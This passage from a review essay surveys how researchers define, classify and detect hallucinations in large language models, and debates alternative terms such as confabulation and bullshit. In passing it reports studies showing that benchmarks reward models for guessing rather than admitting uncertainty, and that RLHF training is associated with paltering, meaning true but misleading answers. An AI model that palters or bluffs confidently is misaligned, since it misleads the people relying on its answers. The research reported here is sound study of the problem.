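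Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, provide some of the better evidence that dividing hallucinations into types matters in practice. They tested hallucination detection methods on six open models. One standard method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to a question and treats wide differences in meaning as a warning. It worked well for extrinsic hallucinations but generally failed on intrinsic ones, plausibly because a model that ignores a document may give the same wrong answer every time. Measuring the model's attention to the input worked better for intrinsic hallucinations.

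Hajji and colleagues take their types from *HalluLens* but credit the training-data definition to Ji's 2023 survey, which does not contain it. They also reject the division into faithfulness and factuality because, they argue, it treats any true answer as faithful. But Huang and colleagues would class a true answer that contradicts its document as unfaithful, as the table shows. Hajji and colleagues' results support separating errors about the input from errors of memory, which Zhang's and Huang's schemes also do.

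*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes an alternative to the competing labels. It defines hallucination as an inaccurate model of the world that shows in the output, and requires each evaluation to state which "world" it uses as a reference and how it handles conflicts between references. For the Olympics on Mars example, an evaluator would have to decide in advance whether the document or reality takes priority. This is more work than choosing one of two labels, but it would settle all four rows of the table.

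### Hallucination as plausible falsehood

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and treats them as a special case of error. It mentions the two types only once, citing Ji and Maynez. There, intrinsic hallucinations contradict the user's prompt, as when a model miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Extrinsic ones "contradict the training data or external reality", which excludes the true additions that the 2022 definition allowed.

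Their main argument compares writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this test often gets the answer wrong, the model must also produce errors when it writes. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

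where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that probability threshold. The last two terms are often small. There are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, for instance, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ low. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

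Kalai and colleagues note that others define hallucination as output not grounded in the training data or prompt, and say their result applies to that definition too. This is because their proof assumes error-free training data, which cannot support a falsehood. Real training data contain errors, so the definitions differ in practice. A conspiracy theory learned from the web is a hallucination under Kalai and colleagues' definition but not under Bang and colleagues'.

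They are more concerned with how benchmarks score uncertainty. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model does best by always guessing. They propose telling models to answer only above a stated level of confidence and taking off points for mistakes. If that level is 50%, each mistake loses one point. Applied to the PreciseWikiQA results, this penalty would reverse the ranking of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, whichever type the wrong answers belong to. GPT-4o would get about 9 points per 100 questions and Llama about 20, although GPT-4o had far more correct answers. The models were not told of any penalty, and might have answered differently if they had been.

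## Is "hallucination" the right word?

Ji and colleagues justify the word "hallucination" in one short paragraph. They use Blom's psychological definition, in which a waking person perceives something without an appropriate outside stimulus, and sum it up as "an unreal perception that feels real." They argue that machine-written text can be similar because it seems to rest on some real context, although nobody can identify that context, and because it is hard to tell from reliable text at first glance.

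The comparison is loose. A person who hallucinates may take the experience for real, but with machine-written text the reader makes that mistake. The comparison also suits extrinsic hallucinations better than intrinsic ones. When a summary places vaccine trials in China, nothing in the article prompted the name. But if it gives the wrong year for the Ebola approval, the system has misreported a stimulus that was there, which psychologists would more naturally call an illusion.

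The word also had an earlier, positive meaning in AI, which Ji and colleagues mention in a footnote. In computer vision, Baker and Kanade used it for adding plausible detail to blurry images, in work that *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) dates to 2000. Others used it for filling in missing parts of a picture. Like an extrinsic hallucination in a summary, the added pixels have no support in the input, but the user wants them. Vision researchers later also applied the word to objects that a captioning system reports but the photograph doesn't contain, which is close to the survey's sense.

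Critics of the word question whether the comparison with perception is accurate, whether the word misleads or harms people, and whether it identifies one kind of error that researchers can measure. The first question is largely a matter of definition. The other two need data, which the critics supply mainly for the third.

### Is the comparison accurate?

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer the term "confabulation" because a language model has no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake one for reality. In psychiatry, confabulation means producing a false memory without meaning to deceive, as some patients with dementia or brain injuries do. These patients reconstruct events from what they know and expect, and Smith and colleagues think a model does something similar when it writes from learned patterns. They concede that "hallucination" is better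 known and more evocative, and that any term from human psychology risks making models sound human.

They then take the analogy too far. Confabulation often accompanies damage to the brain's right hemisphere, so they liken LLMs to a left hemisphere working alone, and human oversight to the missing right one. A doctor should probably check what a chatbot writes about a patient because chatbots make mistakes, and the comparison with brain anatomy doesn't strengthen that argument.

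Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, raise the same kind of objection to "confabulation". They use conceptual metaphor theory, which holds that a metaphor helps people understand one thing by mapping features of another onto it. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because no workable mapping exists, or because the thing it borrows from is unclear. They argue that "hallucination" fails in all three ways because only conscious beings hallucinate, perceiving is different from producing language, and researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are. The meaning of "confabulation" is also disputed, and narrowing it to false memories doesn't help because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember.

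This standard is probably too strict. Pantsar and Fabry themselves give the mind as a machine as an example of a metaphor that works, although machines aren't conscious either. A likeness in behaviour may be enough. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* compares human and machine confabulation on that basis, since both fill gaps and aim at coherence, though by entirely different mechanisms. "Hallucination" can be defended in the same way, because Ji and colleagues also compared how the results appear from outside.

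A technical term doesn't have to keep the meaning it had in its original field. Artificial "neurons", for example, are not cells. Ji and colleagues' definition doesn't mention perception, and a reader can apply it just by comparing a text with its source. The objection from perception is a good criticism of their reason for choosing the word, but it doesn't affect the definition.

In *ChatGPT*, an editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia*, Emsley (2023) rejects the word "hallucination". ChatGPT had suggested that antipsychotic treatment might affect the thalamus, a brain region, and cited five studies in support. The first was real but not about the thalamus, and Emsley could not trace three of the others. When Emsley asked it to check one, ChatGPT apologized and gave another incorrect reference, then a third. Emsley calls these "fabrications and falsifications", using the US Office of Research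 Integrity's definitions of fabrication as making up data or results and falsification as manipulating, changing or omitting them.

These terms separate inventing a study from misreporting a real one, and both can be counted. In one study that Emsley cites, of 115 references in medical articles written by ChatGPT, 47% were invented, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were real and accurate. But the terms come from rules on misconduct and imply that someone is at fault. Emsley accepts "confabulations" if one assumes no malicious intent, and ends by comparing ChatGPT to a colleague with pseudologia fantastica (pathological lying), another term from psychiatry.

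Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) propose "bullshit" instead of "hallucination", in an account that Pantsar and Fabry consider the most developed of its kind. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argues that a liar pays attention to the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. Hicks and colleagues call bullshit "hard" if the speaker also tries to mislead people about his or her aims, and "soft" if not.

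Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they reflect a design meant to produce convincing text, so it still does not intend to tell the truth. The label covers true statements as well as false ones, because the model produces both by the same process. Hicks and colleagues see that as an advantage, since "hallucination" suggests that errors are a malfunction in a system that otherwise reports what it sees. But it also means that "bullshit" can't replace "hallucination" as a name for errors, because it would apply to a correct date as well as an invented court case.

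*Chatbot apologies* (2025) adds that Frankfurt's term "bullshit" doesn't fit everything a chatbot writes. People don't expect an apology to track the truth as an assertion should, so the term doesn't cover apologies unless philosophers broaden it.

"Bullshit" is more promising as a name for something other than hallucination. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure a model's indifference to truth. It reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, is associated with greater indifference and more paltering, meaning true but misleading statements. If training can change how indifferent a model is, then indifference is a matter of degree. The argument by cases doesn't account for this, because it treats every such model as indifferent by design. Paltering also needs its own name, because a misleading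 answer can be true and fully supported by its source.

### Does the word mislead or harm people?

Some psychiatrists object to the term on behalf of patients. Maleki and colleagues report that Østergaard and Nielbo, in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, called the metaphor highly stigmatizing because it links a fault in machines to a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) agree in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*. They first suggested "AI confabulations" in a letter to Teva Brender, who had written about chatbots in medicine. Brender was willing to drop "hallucinations" but replied that "confabulations" made chatbots sound alive. Hatem and colleagues then settled on "AI misinformation", which ChatGPT also recommended when they asked it.

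"Misinformation" avoids both problems, but it is very broad and excludes the true additions that the survey counts as hallucinations. Hatem and colleagues' worry about stigma is reasonable, but they give no data on whether talk of AI hallucinations changes how people treat patients, so they can't show how large the harm is. In a psychiatric clinic, where "hallucination" already has a meaning, another term would prevent confusion regardless of stigma.

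Hicks and colleagues also worry that people who think a model misperceives the world may expect better inputs to cure it, but chatbots connected to databases still made mistakes. More recent evidence suggests that better inputs do help somewhat. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of remedy, and only supplying outside knowledge corrected a substantial share, about 20%, of the most persistent errors. If the word "hallucination" encourages engineers to look for better sources, it isn't misleading them much.

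*Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) proposed that minor errors seem more normal in a chatbot that appears human, so users make less effort to find the cause and remain more satisfied. Two experiments generally supported this. They are only indirect evidence about the choice of word, because they studied how human the chatbot seemed, not what anyone called its errors. A word that makes errors sound human might have a similar effect, which would count against "confabulation" as well as "hallucination".

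The word "hallucination" is now hard to dislodge. Maleki and colleagues note that "hallucinate" was a word of the year for 2023. Pantsar and Fabry point out that OpenAI uses the term in its GPT-4 technical report, even though it acknowledges in a footnote that the term may humanize the model and give people wrong ideas about how it learns. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, agree that such metaphors call for care, but say the word spread because it points to an important phenomenon. Its popularity suggests that people needed a name for fluent falsehoods, but doesn't show that they all mean the same thing by it.

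### Does the word mark out one kind of error?

Maleki and colleagues looked for a shared definition of "hallucination" but found none. They presented the survey's rationale for the term alongside Østergaard and Nielbo's objections, then searched 14 databases in medicine, computing and other fields for English-language work from January 2013 to October 2023. Of 3,753 records, 333 defined hallucination in LLMs, either directly or by citing another paper. Even within translation, authors described it as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate", or abnormal and unrelated to the original. The team found hardly any definitions outside computer science that predated ChatGPT.

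The search was broad but uneven. For example, the team cut 17,000 Google Scholar results to 89 by requiring exact phrases. The 333 definitions are therefore not a representative sample, though the audit by Venkit and colleagues produced similar findings.

Maleki and colleagues also collected replacements, of which they favour "fabrication", "stochastic parroting" and "hasty generalization". These are not obviously more precise than "hallucination". Some papers use "fabrication" or "confabulation" without defining them. "Stochastic parroting" refers to a supposed cause, repeating patterns from training data without understanding them, which would also operate when the answers are true.

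In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) give "confabulation" a positive meaning. They grant that it humanizes models, as "hallucination" does, and that both terms come from psychiatry, but point out that healthy people also confabulate, filling gaps in a story to make sense of it. They define confabulation as a "latent narrative impulse" to produce fuller and more coherent text, and argue that researchers who try to eliminate it may remove a useful ability, with possible uses in creative writing and the design of new proteins.

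To support this, they trained a classifier to score how much a text resembles a story, from 0 to 1, and applied it to three collections of dialogue. Hallucinated replies had the higher average in each:

| Collection | Who wrote the replies | Hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated ones | 0.655 | 0.638 |

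The gap is smallest in HaluEval, the only collection with hallucinations from a modern chatbot. The result in FaithDial is clear, but it concerns text that people wrote. Story-like replies were also more coherent, but the relationship was so weak (a pseudo-R² of 0.004) that one score barely helps predict the other. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether users benefit. Their results give some reason not to treat every invention as worthless, but an annotator could not use "narrative impulse" to decide which sentences to mark.

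Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulations" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, a definition that a computer can apply. Arbitrary means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the model's random choice of words. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They exclude consistent errors caused by wrong training data, lies told for a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think it is unhelpful to group all of these under "hallucination".

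They detect confabulations with semantic entropy, the method that Hajji and colleagues later tested. It groups ten answers to the same question by meaning, treating two as equivalent if each implies the other. In the simplest version, it then calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Ten answers with one meaning score 0, an even split between two meanings scores 0.69, and ten different meanings score 2.30. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had a higher score than a right one about 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Three rival methods managed about 69% or 70%.

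This result shows that right and wrong answers differ, on average, in a way that software can detect without being told which are which. That weakens an objection in *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), that "hallucination" is only a person's judgement after the fact and that nothing meaningful separates one output from another, because "there is no algorithm for truth". There is still no such algorithm, and semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats every time.

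Kim and colleagues also chose "confabulation" as a narrower term, but defined it differently. For them, a hallucination is a wrong answer that the model gives without expressing doubt. It is a confabulation if rephrasing the question, changing the instructions and adjusting the randomness all fail to produce the right answer, and a "semantic illusion" if any of these changes works. The name "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

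The two definitions overlap in only one of three common cases:

| Behaviour when asked repeatedly | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong, as with sotorasib | Confabulation | Semantic illusion, if the first answer was wrong |
| A different wrong answer each time, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

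Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so the meaning of "confabulation" has shifted even within one research group. Both teams appeal to the clinical term, but Kim and colleagues emphasize the missing memory, while Farquhar and colleagues emphasize the arbitrary filling of the gap. Other papers that use the 2024 sense include *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* and *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*. Readers therefore have to check how each new paper defines "confabulation", just as they do with "hallucination".

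The distinctions are still useful, whatever they are called. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions without documents. Seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. This distinction requires no knowledge of the training data, unlike the definition in *HalluLens*, and about ten rephrasings give fairly stable labels.

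The labels depend on which prompts the researchers try. When the prompt did not invite the models to admit doubt, 36% of their errors counted as confabulations. The figure fell to 4% when Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", because the models then expressed uncertainty on most of those questions. Trying more rephrasings can also change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their confabulation rate as an upper limit on what a model cannot recall.

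They also found that 23 of 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination said the field should distinguish it from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had made this distinction.
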